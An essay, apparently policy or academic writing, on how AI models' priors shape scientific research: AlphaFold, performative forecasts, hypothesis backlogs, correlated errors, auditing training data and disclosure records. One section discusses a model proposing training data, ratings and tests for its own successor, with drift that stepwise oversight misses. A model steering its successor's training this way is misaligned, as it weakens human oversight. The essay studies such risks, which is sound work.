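One of Hill and Stein's examples is fertilisation in zebrafish. Andrea Pauli's team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions included Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction and no experimental structure. These predictions led the team to hypothesise that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and further experiments supported this hypothesis.

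Meanwhile, experimenters kept solving structures at almost the same rate, although a single one can take years and cost $100,000 or more. Most of the structures deposited near the end of the study relied on data collected after AlphaFold's release, so experimenters weren't just finishing old projects. Hill and Stein suggest that they might have continued partly out of habit, since people like to continue the work they trained for. But predictions also contain errors, as Terwilliger and colleagues' comparison showed, and an experiment can show what shape a protein takes with a particular drug attached.

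AlphaFold also made some of the experiments easier. Crystallographers usually interpret their X-ray data by starting from the known structure of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement. This used to be hard for a protein with no solved relatives. By early 2024, more than half of the crystallographers who reported a starting structure for such proteins had taken it from AlphaFold, compared with about 10 per cent for proteins with a solved relative.

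*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that experimenters also changed which proteins they studied. Before AlphaFold, the share of new structures from unfamiliar protein families had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicted with high confidence. This fits the idea that AlphaFold drew people to unfamiliar proteins, though someone who had already chosen one would also have more reason to use and cite AlphaFold.

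The widening hasn't visibly reached medicine. Hill and Stein found no increase in published experiments that test possible drugs on the previously unsolved proteins, although the estimates are noisy and companies keep many such experiments private. Researchers can't tell from a predicted shape alone whether a protein matters in a disease, so they may have to do more basic research before drug testing.

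### Why one prior narrows a field and another widens it

AlphaFold is a single model that a whole field uses, and it seems to have widened that field. Using the same model therefore can't be enough to cause narrowing. Sun and colleagues explain the difference by where a tool helps most. They define its information gain as

r(z) = h_after(z) / h_before(z)

where z is a project's distance from what is already known, and h is the chance of success that a scientist sees in it, with and without the tool. If r is larger for familiar projects, they call the tool data-reinforcing. If it is larger for unfamiliar ones, the tool is frontier-expanding.

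Suppose a scientist can afford only one of two projects, which cost the same. Success is worth 1 for the familiar project and 3 for the novel one. The table shows her chance of success, with the expected value in brackets.

| | Familiar project | Novel project | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 50% (0.50) | 10% (0.30) | Familiar |
| Data-reinforcing tool | 80% (0.80) | 12% (0.36) | Familiar |
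| Frontier-expanding tool | 55% (0.55) | 30% (0.90) | Novel |

The data-reinforcing tool makes both projects more likely to succeed, but it increases the familiar project's advantage. If some of her colleagues valued novelty slightly more than she does and were close to choosing the other project, the tool would keep them on the familiar one too. A tool can therefore narrow the range of research in a field without making any project harder.

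By this account, AlphaFold widened its field because it had learned regularities that carry over to unfamiliar proteins. Hill and Stein found that its confidence was nearly the same for proteins with and without experimental structures. Molecular replacement by itself was data-reinforcing because it worked best on proteins whose relatives had known structures, and AlphaFold extended it to others. However, Sun and colleagues proposed their model to explain a result they already had, so it still needs a test on a tool whose effect isn't yet known.

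A language model could narrow the range of research or widen it. Its training data mostly covers well-studied subjects, and the small model that Igoe and colleagues trained became much worse at telling good hypotheses from bad ones in a field left out of its training. Scientists also seem to use AI mostly on familiar problems. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of 207,049 research sessions with Claude found that scientists used it most where it already performed well, and not on the problems they considered hardest. But a model trained on several literatures can connect them as Swanson did, which helps most where no specialist has looked.

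Another difference, which Sun and colleagues' model leaves out, is that DeepMind released predictions for almost every known protein without ranking the proteins by how much they deserved study. Pauli used the database to study fertilisation, and someone else used it to study malaria. AlphaFold gave them a prior about the answers to their questions, but they chose the questions themselves. If DeepMind had instead published a list of the hundred most promising proteins, research might well have narrowed, even with equally accurate predictions.

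### Predictions that come true because people follow them

A system that recommends topics can also make its own predictions look accurate. Philosophers and social scientists call a prediction performative when it changes the thing it predicts. In Khosrowi's example, an economic model predicts that a bank will run short of cash, customers hear of the prediction and withdraw their money, and the bank runs short.

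Now suppose that 100 scientists choose each year between two equally good topics, A and B. Last year, by chance, 52 chose A. A system trained to predict popular topics forecasts that A will be the more popular again. If nobody sees the forecast, it is no better than a coin toss. Suppose instead that the system recommends A, that a share f of the scientists follow the recommendation, and that the rest split evenly on average. The expected share working on A is

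f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2

If 30 per cent follow the recommendation, the expected share choosing A is 65 per cent. The forecast would then fail only if at least 50 of the 70 independent scientists chose B by chance, which would happen less than once in a thousand years. The next version of the system learns from these choices and recommends A again. Its developers can truthfully report that its forecasts are almost always right, but their accuracy figures would be the same if B were the better topic, because the system has no information about which topic is better.

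Scientists might instead avoid A because they expect many others to choose it. If 30 per cent did so, A's expected share would fall to 35 per cent and the forecast would usually fail. So we can't learn much about the quality of the advice from whether the forecast succeeds after release. Testing the system on old papers avoids this problem, because its forecasts can't have influenced them, but shows only that it can predict what people would have done anyway.

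Khosrowi distinguishes five effects that such systems could have. They could speed up work that people would have done anyway, open up good projects that people would have missed, steer people away from bad projects, draw them into worthless ones, or crowd out good ones. Telling these effects apart requires knowing what scientists would have done without the advice, which Khosrowi thinks may require experiments. For instance, a funder could show recommendations to a randomly chosen half of its applicants and compare the range and results of the two groups' projects. Because the groups would read each other's papers, the recommendations would also have some effect on the group that did not see them, so it might be better to randomise whole fields.

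In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied the messages of 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When exploring possible directions, the scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or assess it. OpenAI reports on its page about the study, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, that 68 per cent used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The scientists had signed up for the plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most.

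Nobody knows yet whether using the same models is narrowing what scientists study. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) quotes the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik, who warns that work could cluster on the same hot topics. In the same article, Liao says it is still unknown how many of the AI's ideas end up in papers. Each scientist describes her own problem to the model, which should make its suggestions more varied than those on a public list. But switching to another company's model may not add much variety, because models seem to share leanings.

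### More ideas than laboratories can test

In the opening example, each laboratory could test only two hypotheses. Real laboratories' capacity for testing also seems to be falling relative to the supply of ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

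The team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and the figures are the scientists' own impressions. The survey didn't measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many seemed worth considering. The quality of the hypotheses matters for deciding whether to pay for more experiments or filter ideas earlier.

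The more hypotheses a laboratory has waiting to be tested, the more influence goes to whoever ranks them. If a laboratory has ten hypotheses a year and tests eight, the order hardly matters. If a model raises the number to 40 and the laboratory tests ten, the ranking determines which 30 go untested. A laboratory that uses a second model to rank the first one's ideas has handed over much of its agenda-setting without deciding to.

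People may also prefer ideas that are easy to test. A computer scientist can often check an idea at her desk, whereas a biologist may need animals. James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that automation so far mostly covers some kinds of chemistry experiment. About half of the surveyed scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. Both can be true if AI shows scientists more possibilities and they still choose the ones most likely to produce a paper.

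Laboratories could protect the range of research by testing some hypotheses from outside the top of the model's list. Suppose each of the 50 laboratories in the opening example tests the model's first choice and one other hypothesis drawn at random. Each can then expect 0.4 true findings instead of 0.6, but the field can expect 4.3 different ones instead of 0.6. The random tests would also show how often the model's low-ranked hypotheses are true, which nobody can learn while those hypotheses go untested. A laboratory gains nothing by doing this alone, so a funder would probably have to pay for the random tests.

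## Who should be able to examine how a model's priors were formed

Random tests can show that a model ranks some good hypotheses too low, but they can't show why. That requires examining how the model's priors were formed, and for most commercial models only the developer can do this. Whether other people should have access depends on what they would learn that an ordinary experiment wouldn't show, and on the drawbacks of letting them in.

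### Output, prior and formation

People who want more scrutiny of AI in science may want to examine a model's output, its prior or how that prior was formed. For the model that keeps suggesting garnets to a chemist who wants a solid that conducts lithium ions, the output is one suggestion, such as a garnet with some tantalum added. The chemist can make and measure the material without knowing anything about the model. The prior is the model's general leaning towards garnets. She can measure that by asking hundreds of differently worded questions, which requires access to the model but not its training data. The leaning could have arisen at any stage from the published papers to the prompt, and tracing how it formed requires the corpus, the post-training data and a copy of the model from before post-training.

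Readers can find errors in a model's outputs without inside knowledge. Xena notes that a sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers. Measuring priors takes more work, but outsiders have measured several, as Cho and Koshiyama did by changing one sentence at a time. Outsiders have seldom been able to study how priors are formed.

Two models can have the same prior for different reasons. One might favour garnets because they did well in the experiments it learned from, and another because a company that sells garnets supplied some of its post-training data. Both would give the chemist the same list today, and she might never tell them apart by asking questions. But if later experiments showed garnets doing poorly, the first model would probably change once its developer added the new papers, while the second might not.

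### Errors that no single test reveals

When a laboratory has more hypotheses than it can test, the biases of the model that ranks them determine which go untested. Testing a highly ranked hypothesis can show that the model was wrong about it, but not that a better one was ranked low or never proposed. A second model acting as judge, or another laboratory, might find the better hypothesis, but only if it doesn't share the first model's biases.

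Shared blind spots can make it much more likely that every laboratory misses the same correct hypothesis. Suppose 50 laboratories each use a model with a 90 per cent chance of missing a correct but unfashionable hypothesis. The chance that all 50 miss it is about 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰) if the misses are independent, but 90 per cent if they all have the same cause. Nobody would notice the omission, even if every laboratory ran its experiments flawlessly and published only true results.

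Real models are somewhere in between. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Song and colleagues, who found that the errors of leading models from four companies had correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. Song and colleagues attribute this to shared training text rather than similar design. As Jo's example of easy and hard questions showed, some of the correlation could come from the questions themselves. Outsiders can't settle this while companies keep their training text private, which is a reason to let somebody see it.

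Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes a mild case of the same difficulty. A doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers from the University of California used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways to produce proofs for the same problem. Readers can check each proof separately, so the overlap mostly raises questions about credit. But if two laboratories had got the same drug from one model, readers might well have taken the agreement as evidence for the drug.

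### If a claim has passed its test, does its origin matter?

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a person arrives at an idea, the context of discovery, from how she defends it to others, the context of justification. Karl Popper likewise thought that philosophers should study how scientists test theories and leave the origin of ideas to psychologists. August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves. On this view, once a garnet suggested by a model has passed its test, only historians should care how the model was trained.

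This would be convincing if one test settled the matter. Suppose that models A and B each propose 1,000 hypotheses, and that laboratories test them all with experiments as reliable as the dietary trials in the earlier example, which came out positive for 80 per cent of true hypotheses and 5 per cent of false ones. If a share π of a model's hypotheses is true, the probability that a positive result is true is

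0.8π / [0.8π + 0.05(1 − π)]

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hypotheses that are true (π) | 10% | 2% |
| True hypotheses with a positive test | 80 | 16 |
| False hypotheses with a positive test | 45 | 49 |
| Probability that a positive result is true | 64% | 25% |

A reader would be right to believe a paper from one model and doubt a paper from the other, even if both reported the same methods and statistics. The medical researcher John Ioannidis made much the same point about human research. Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* quotes his conclusion that a finding is less likely to be true when scientists test many relationships and do little to narrow them down first.

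A defender of Reichenbach could fairly reply that the formula uses the share of hypotheses that are true, not the reason for that share, so anyone who knows the share from past tests has no need to examine the training data. Repeating the tests also narrows the gap. After a second independent positive result the probabilities are 97 and 84 per cent, and after a third they are almost equal. The figures therefore mainly support knowing how good a model's prior is. They support examining how it was formed only where repeat tests are expensive and past tests are few or unlike the new ones. In mathematics, a proof checker almost never passes an invalid proof, so a model's training hardly affects how confident we can be in a checked theorem. For a disease that develops slowly, by contrast, one trial may provide the only evidence for a decade.

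A model's priors can also affect how scientists interpret a test's results. Data & Society's *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) Request for Information* (2025) describes what the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. At the edge of a field, scientists can't tell whether an experiment worked without knowing the right answer, which they can learn only from an experiment that worked. If a drug from a model's list has no effect, the drug may be useless or the cells may have been in poor condition. A scientist who asks the same model which explanation is more likely may get an answer that reflects the prior that put the drug on the list.

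Popper saw part of the problem when he imagined a machine that works out laws from what it observes, in a passage quoted by Cosmos Institute. Its makers would first have to build in what counts as relevant or similar, which he called the machine's "inborn" selection principles. The makers of a language model don't write such principles down, but their choices of training data and what to reward have a similar effect.

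### Human priors and track records

Scientists' priors are opaque too. Nobody audits what a professor has read, and her own account of where her ideas come from may be wrong. This is an argument against requiring developers to reveal everything before any scientist uses a model, but not against asking them to declare interests or looking more closely when there are signs of trouble. Scientific institutions already ask how people formed their judgments when an interest may have distorted them. Journals ask researchers who run drug trials who paid them, and funders keep applicants' close collaborators off their panels, though nobody has to provide a full biography. Models also differ from scientists in scale, since a professor's leanings affect her group and perhaps her field, while a popular model's leanings can affect thousands of laboratories at once.

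Castellacci and colleagues give a version of the argument that a good track record is also enough. Computer help counts as cheating in chess because the game exists to test unaided players, whereas science exists to produce knowledge, so the method shouldn't matter if the output is better. They accept this only partly, because nobody can verify that an insight came from a reproducible process if the process can't be reconstructed. That isn't a strong reply, since Kekulé credited a dream for his idea that benzene is a ring, and the dream wasn't reproducible either.

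A better reply is that track records build up slowly. In the example above, 12.5 per cent of model A's hypotheses would test positive and 6.5 per cent of model B's. Telling these rates apart takes about 160 tests, if we want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a model like B and a 5 per cent risk of wrongly flagging one like A. A laboratory that tests ten hypotheses a year would need 16 years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model many times. Fifty such laboratories could do it in about four months if they pooled every result, including the failures. But even the pooled record would cover only hypotheses that had ranked high enough for someone to test.

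A track record is enough to justify using a model when tests are quick and the new questions resemble the old ones. Biologists had good reason to use AlphaFold after its success in blind tests, even if they didn't know how DeepMind had trained it.

### Criticism, goals and the cost of mistakes

Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that science gets its objectivity from criticism within a community, not from the neutrality of individual scientists. People seldom notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, so a community needs members who don't share it. Longino set four conditions for criticism to work. There must be public places for it, such as journals and meetings. Critics and the people they criticise must share some standards. The community must change its views in response to good criticism, and it must judge arguments on their merits rather than by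 the power of whoever makes them.

Commercial models meet these conditions badly. A scientist can publish a criticism of a model's leanings, but the developer doesn't have to respond, there is no agreed standard for how much leaning is too much, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Longino's account also implies that even a competent examiner wouldn't be enough alone, because that examiner's own assumptions would escape criticism, though it doesn't require every critic to see the training data.

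In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher argued that which truths are worth finding depends on people's interests as well as on the facts. In his ideal, representatives of different groups learn from experts and from one another, then settle a research agenda together. Pharmacologists are the right people to judge whether a drug will probably work, but they have no special authority over whether a likely cure for baldness should come before an unlikely one for sleeping sickness. If a model ranks both on a single list, the ranking in effect settles that question, and people with sleeping sickness have had no say in it.

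The two kinds of question can't always be separated. In 1953 Richard Rudner pointed out that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be surer that a drug contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk. In 2000 Heather Douglas showed that inductive risk also affects earlier steps in research, such as how pathologists classify borderline tumours in rats exposed to dioxin.

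Ranking hypotheses is another such step. If a hypothesis has a probability p of being true, missing a true one costs m and an accurate test costs c, the test is worth running when

p × m > c

If missing a true hypothesis is 20 times as bad as using the resources to test one, any hypothesis with a probability above 5 per cent is worth testing. If it is only twice as bad, the cut-off is 50 per cent. People who agree about every probability can therefore want different shortlists. The raters who teach a model which ideas sound sensible help to set its cut-off, probably without being asked how much a missed hypothesis would harm a patient.

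Heidari and Mohseni divide authority over research between stakeholders and researchers. Stakeholders, meaning human institutions and the communities that research affects, should decide its goals, priorities and uses, while researchers should decide about hypotheses, methods and interpretations. The two groups may need to decide together when a choice of method depends on how serious an error would be. Neither group should hand its authority to AI.

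Heidari and Mohseni think people should deliberate over an AI's proposals even if it knows exactly what the public wants. They would welcome the proposals, but they compare adopting them without deliberation to declaring an election winner from a perfect forecast without holding the vote. The analogy seems right for big decisions, such as how much to spend on neglected diseases. For routine decisions, they accept delegating to AI as long as people set the standards and can reject its proposals. People can't do either very well unless stakeholders can find out which goals a developer trained its model to favour, and researchers can find out how the model weighs evidence.

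### Seven possible examiners

| Examiner | Would need to see | Could find | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher using the model | Prompts, search results, rejected hypotheses | Effects of wording, retrieval and ranking | Wants to publish; can't see the training |
| Peer reviewers | The same, and the number of failed tests | Selective reporting | Little time; one paper at a time |
| Independent auditors | Corpus, post-training data, earlier versions of the model | Where a leaning came from | Trade secrets, security, cost, capture |
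| Funders and regulators | Projects and results from many laboratories | Narrowing across a field | Political aims; limited expertise |
| Affected publics | A plain account of goals, cut-offs and low-ranked topics | Missing questions; misjudged costs of error | Technical detail; uneven representation |
| The developer | Has nearly everything already | Most of the above | Judges its own product |
| Other AI systems | Whatever people give them | Patterns in more text than people can read | May share the leaning |

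The researcher can check the effects of wording and retrieval cheaply, before anyone spends money on a test. However, disclosing that she used AI can put her at a disadvantage. Castellacci and colleagues cite figures showing that only 1.5 per cent of medical manuscripts disclose the use of a language model, and that people rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they know AI helped. Because the author bears that penalty while everyone else benefits, voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough.

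She may also lack the expertise to judge the model's choices. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years, while the model's work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher in charge wasn't a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project. One agent had tried to dismiss the idea that led to the attack as infeasible before another found a way to make it work. If the idea had been dropped, he probably would not have known that a workable attack had been missed.

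Peer reviewers could ask how many of a model's hypotheses the authors had tested, which would help distinguish a model like A from one like B. But they could do little to examine how the model's priors were formed. They can't even rely on reproducing the authors' exchange with the model, because, as Data & Society points out, the same prompt can produce different answers each time. Reviewers are also overstretched. An audit that Castellacci and colleagues cite found one fabricated reference for every 277 medical papers in the first weeks of 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. Reviewers who miss fabricated references are unlikely to catch a subtle leaning in a model's priors.

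Independent auditors seem best placed to examine how a model's priors were formed. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason for a developer not to publish its training corpus, but a weaker reason to refuse to show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Keeping auditors independent is harder. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, and any auditor depends on the developer's cooperation. Data & Society wants public money for auditing data and for standards on recording where the data come from, which would reduce that dependence. How much auditors would find is also uncertain. Researchers have traced some model habits to their source, such as the stories about a lighthouse, but a preference for one kind of biological mechanism could come from millions of scattered sentences.

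Funders see applications from many laboratories, so they could notice if 50 applicants proposed the same two hypotheses. Heidari and Mohseni want applicants to submit a plan for their use of AI, and funders to keep a wide range of questions open. But Jimenez and colleagues warn that methods and ideas could become still more uniform if funders naively used AI to judge applications, because proposals might score well for resembling past ones. A government that can inspect how a model forms its priors can also press the developer to change them, so it would probably be safer for regulators to require audits than to carry them out.

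Members of the public would gain little from access to a training corpus. They could do more with a plain account of what a model ranks high and low and how it treats the consequences of a mistake. Lack of expertise can be overcome. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists learned enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers over the design of drug trials, and they won changes. But those activists were unusually well organised, and many people with neglected diseases have no such group to speak for them.

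The developer can see the most and is the only one that can retrain the model, so it has to be one of the examiners. But it has a reason to overlook a leaning that customers like, and its staff may not know a given field well enough to recognise a leaning there. Other AI systems could read more of a corpus than any team of people. They would be most useful for work that people can check, such as finding the passages that seem to lie behind a leaning. They would be less reliable at judging whether the leaning is reasonable, because they may share it.

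On balance, researchers and reviewers should examine a model's outputs and priors, while auditors whom the developer didn't choose should examine how the priors were formed. The auditors could report on goals and cut-offs to funders and the public without releasing the data. Each group would then have a task it can do, though the arrangement would work only if developers had to cooperate.

### Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography

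On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Its security relies on the difficulty of finding certain points in a lattice, a regular grid of points that here has hundreds of dimensions. An internal research version of Claude found the results. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

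An outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the work. CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic had shared the results with several of them on 16 November. The attack applies to lattices with extra algebraic structure, and for a fixed number of components its cost grows roughly as

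n^(log n)

where n is the size of each component. If we ignore constants and take logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises this from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹. A cost of 2ⁿ would rise from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸. In practice the attack is harmless for now, because the American standards keep n at 256 and get their extra security by adding components. Even against the weakest versions it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits.

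Examining the output seems to be enough for the attack. Cryptographers can read the algorithm and calculate the computing resources it needs, and the model's training doesn't affect whether the attack works. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate those resources, which is a reasonable use of AI as an examiner because people can check a calculation.

Anthropic said it had found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. CIRG treats this, together with new theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that those systems can resist quantum computers. How much the failed search adds to that evidence depends on how likely the model was to find a weakness if one existed. If a cryptographer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has an undiscovered weakness, the failed search should lower her estimate to about 1 per cent if the model would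 have found an existing weakness 90 per cent of the time, but only to about 8 per cent if it would have found one 20 per cent of the time.

CIRG asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each. These records would help cryptographers estimate how good the search was, but the request doesn't cover training data. How a model's priors were formed could also matter, because a model that had learned from thousands of papers that unstructured lattices are safe might abandon promising attacks too early. A log of the hours spent wouldn't reveal this.

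The panel had the expertise that the HAWK researcher lacked. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design both standards, which is a good reason to include him but also a reason to include members with no stake in them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, quotes a denial that the panel belongs to Anthropic, which shows how quickly people ask whether a company has captured a panel. Anthropic did decide who would see the drafts first and when. It had done something similar in August with a result described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Two of its own mathematicians validated that result, and two outside experts examined it at short notice.

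Security is the best argument against wider access, since anyone who could query the model freely could also use it to look for attacks. The argument also applies to some outputs. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic* that the two companies found weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing unreleased models, and say there is no immediate threat. But secrecy can also cause harm. Martin writes that two weeks of rumours before the lattice papers came out included false claims that somebody had broken RSA, an older and widely used system. Google had earlier kept a quantum-computing breakthrough secret to prevent misuse, but Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that this backfired.

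Developers also decide which problems such models work on. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. This may be wise, but this choice of research questions affects everyone who uses the internet, and Kitcher would not leave it to one company. A small group of vetted cryptographers could examine the search records, and the model itself under supervision, without helping attackers much. Studying the model's training would help them little in assessing an attack, but it might help a good deal in assessing claims of safety.

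### A model that proposes research on its successor

A company could use its model to propose and rank experiments for building its next model. The current model might suggest which papers to add to the corpus, how raters should score answers, or which tests the new model must pass. Its prior would then help form the next model's prior. Jimenez and colleagues list unsafe self-improvement among six governance problems, and want someone to monitor the feedback from AI outputs into training and any changes AI makes to AI systems.

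Small changes could add up without anyone noticing. Suppose a model starts with no preference between two lines of research, and each new generation multiplies the odds in favour of one of them by 1.5. The probability of that line rises from 50 per cent to 60, 69, 77, 84 and then 88. An examiner who compares each model only with the one before it never sees a change of more than ten points, even though the fifth successor differs from the original by 38. A company should therefore keep its old models for comparison, and an auditor should be able to query them.

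The company could reply, like Reichenbach, that the source of a proposal doesn't matter because it tests every one. This is a good answer for a proposal to make training faster, since anyone can check the result by timing a training run. But it is poor for a proposal to improve the model's scientific judgment, because the test would need a measure of good judgment, and the present model may have suggested that measure or scored the answers.

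The company may also weigh mistakes differently from the people affected by them. Suppose a thorough examination costs 1 million dollars and has a 2 per cent chance of finding a serious hidden leaning in time to remove it. If releasing the model with that leaning would cost the company 20 million dollars, the examination's expected benefit to the company is 0.4 million, so even a careful company would save money by skipping it. If the same leaning would also cost the laboratories that use the model 500 million dollars in wasted research, the expected benefit to them is 10 million.

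Most of the seven examiners can do little here. Peer reviewers may never see a paper, and outside researchers have no access to an unfinished model. Another model from the same company would be useful for comparison but a poor judge. That leaves the developer's own staff and independent auditors, who would need to see the proposals before training starts, and a regulator that could require this access. Protecting trade secrets matters more here than in any other case, because the plan for the next model may be the company's most valuable asset, and a leak could also help people who want to misuse it. The auditors should therefore be few and have strict confidentiality duties. Speed matters to the company too, so the auditors could ignore proposals that only make a calculation faster and focus on those that change the data, the ratings or the measures of success.

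Human direction is harder to secure in a company than in a university. Heidari and Mohseni propose that a named person answer for each research question, give reasons for pursuing it and have real power to reject the model's proposal. A company could easily adopt that rule, but Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that the scientific community's norms don't bind AI companies in the same way as they bind scientists. Companies also normally choose their research without asking the public. The case for giving outsiders a say therefore depends on how many people will rely on the successor. If only the company's staff were going to use it, the company would have a much better claim to decide alone.

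## Records, registration and access: how the examination can be done

Suppose a laboratory that studies lung fibrosis, in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs, asks a commercial language model for 20 proteins that a drug might block to treat the disease. The scientists pick the third on the list, partly because they already have a compound that blocks it. In their experiment, lung cells treated with the compound produce less scar tissue, and they write a paper. A reader who wants to know how much the model's biases shaped this result could look at several kinds of evidence, from a sentence in the paper to the model's training data.

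### The disclosure statement

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks authors to disclose which AI tool they used and for what purpose. "We used a language model to help identify candidate targets" would probably be enough. From that sentence, a reader learns that a model had some part in the choice, but not what the scientists asked, that there were 19 other proteins, or where theirs ranked on the list. *Disclosure is not documentation* reserves the term "documentation" for a structured record of how AI entered the work and how people checked its output.

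Few papers contain such a record. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* reports on 547 environmental science papers from 2024 to 2026 that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which of its suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised.

Other authors don't disclose their use of AI. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, in which 17 per cent of mid-career respondents said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47 per cent said they hadn't but would be willing to.

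Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, thinks disclosure rules are impossible to enforce. Software that detects machine-written text can't tell whether someone asked a model for an argument and then wrote every sentence herself, so honest authors have to explain themselves while dishonest ones disclose nothing. He reports that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* doesn't require AI disclosures, though its editor says that AI used to conduct the research still belongs in the methods. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed disclosure. His own statement is a good example, since it names the model and lists what he used it for, including finding words he could recall only by their definitions.

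Turner's argument is convincing for help with writing, because a reader can judge a sentence without knowing who drafted it. It is weaker for the fibrosis paper, since nobody can judge a choice among 20 proteins after seeing only one of them. The cardiology journal's rule might not help, because the authors could decide that an early chat about targets wasn't part of conducting the research.

### The decision record

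In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026), an information scientist at the University of Bergen, makes this complaint about journals in general. Journals ask whether researchers used AI, but not which choices it shaped, even though AI now helps decide what to study. Trattner proposes a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check those choices. For the choice of protein, an entry might have the following fields.

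| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and date | Which protein to block first; 4 March, before any experiment |
| Question put to the model | "List 20 proteins that a drug could block to reduce scarring in the lung" |
| Options offered | All 20, in the model's order |
| Choice and reason | No. 3; we already have a compound that blocks it |
| Options dropped | Nos. 1 and 2, no compound available; nos. 4 to 20, not discussed |
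| Checks | Two of us read six papers on no. 3 |
| Who decided | A named person |
| Plan without the model | A protein that isn't on the list |

A reader would learn from this that the scientists gave 17 of the proteins no attention and chose between the first three for convenience. The last field records what the scientists would have done otherwise, which nobody can work out from the finished paper. The date matters too, because scientists who fill in the form after a success will probably remember better reasons than the ones they had.

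An entry like this might take ten minutes, so a project with 30 such decisions would need about five hours. But people can only record an influence they notice. If the model's answer led everyone to think about proteins and forget that stiff tissue can itself cause scarring, no field in the record would show it. The record also can't show why the model ranked the protein third.

Software can keep some of the records. In *TRACE*, Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026) describe a working set of tools that records what researchers asked an AI agent, what the agent chose, what somebody checked and who accepted the result. Work that nobody has accepted remains visible as such, so people can take it up at their own pace. The records are plain files kept with the project, and the tools need no server or particular model. The principles come from software engineering and security research, where teams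 have long had to track changes by many contributors. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite have used the tools themselves but haven't yet tested whether the tools improve research. They next plan a pilot study comparing teams with and without the tools.

### The full log

In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a record of the exchange with the model. They treat the use of a model as a research object, to be packaged and shared like a dataset. At a minimum, the package holds the model's version and settings, the prompts, the outputs, and edits that distinguish the model's suggestions from the authors' final decisions. A short "inspection card" summarises it. In the fibrosis case, a log might show that the scientists' first request produced a quite different list, and that they got the list in their decision record only after adding "proteins with existing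 inhibitors" to the request.

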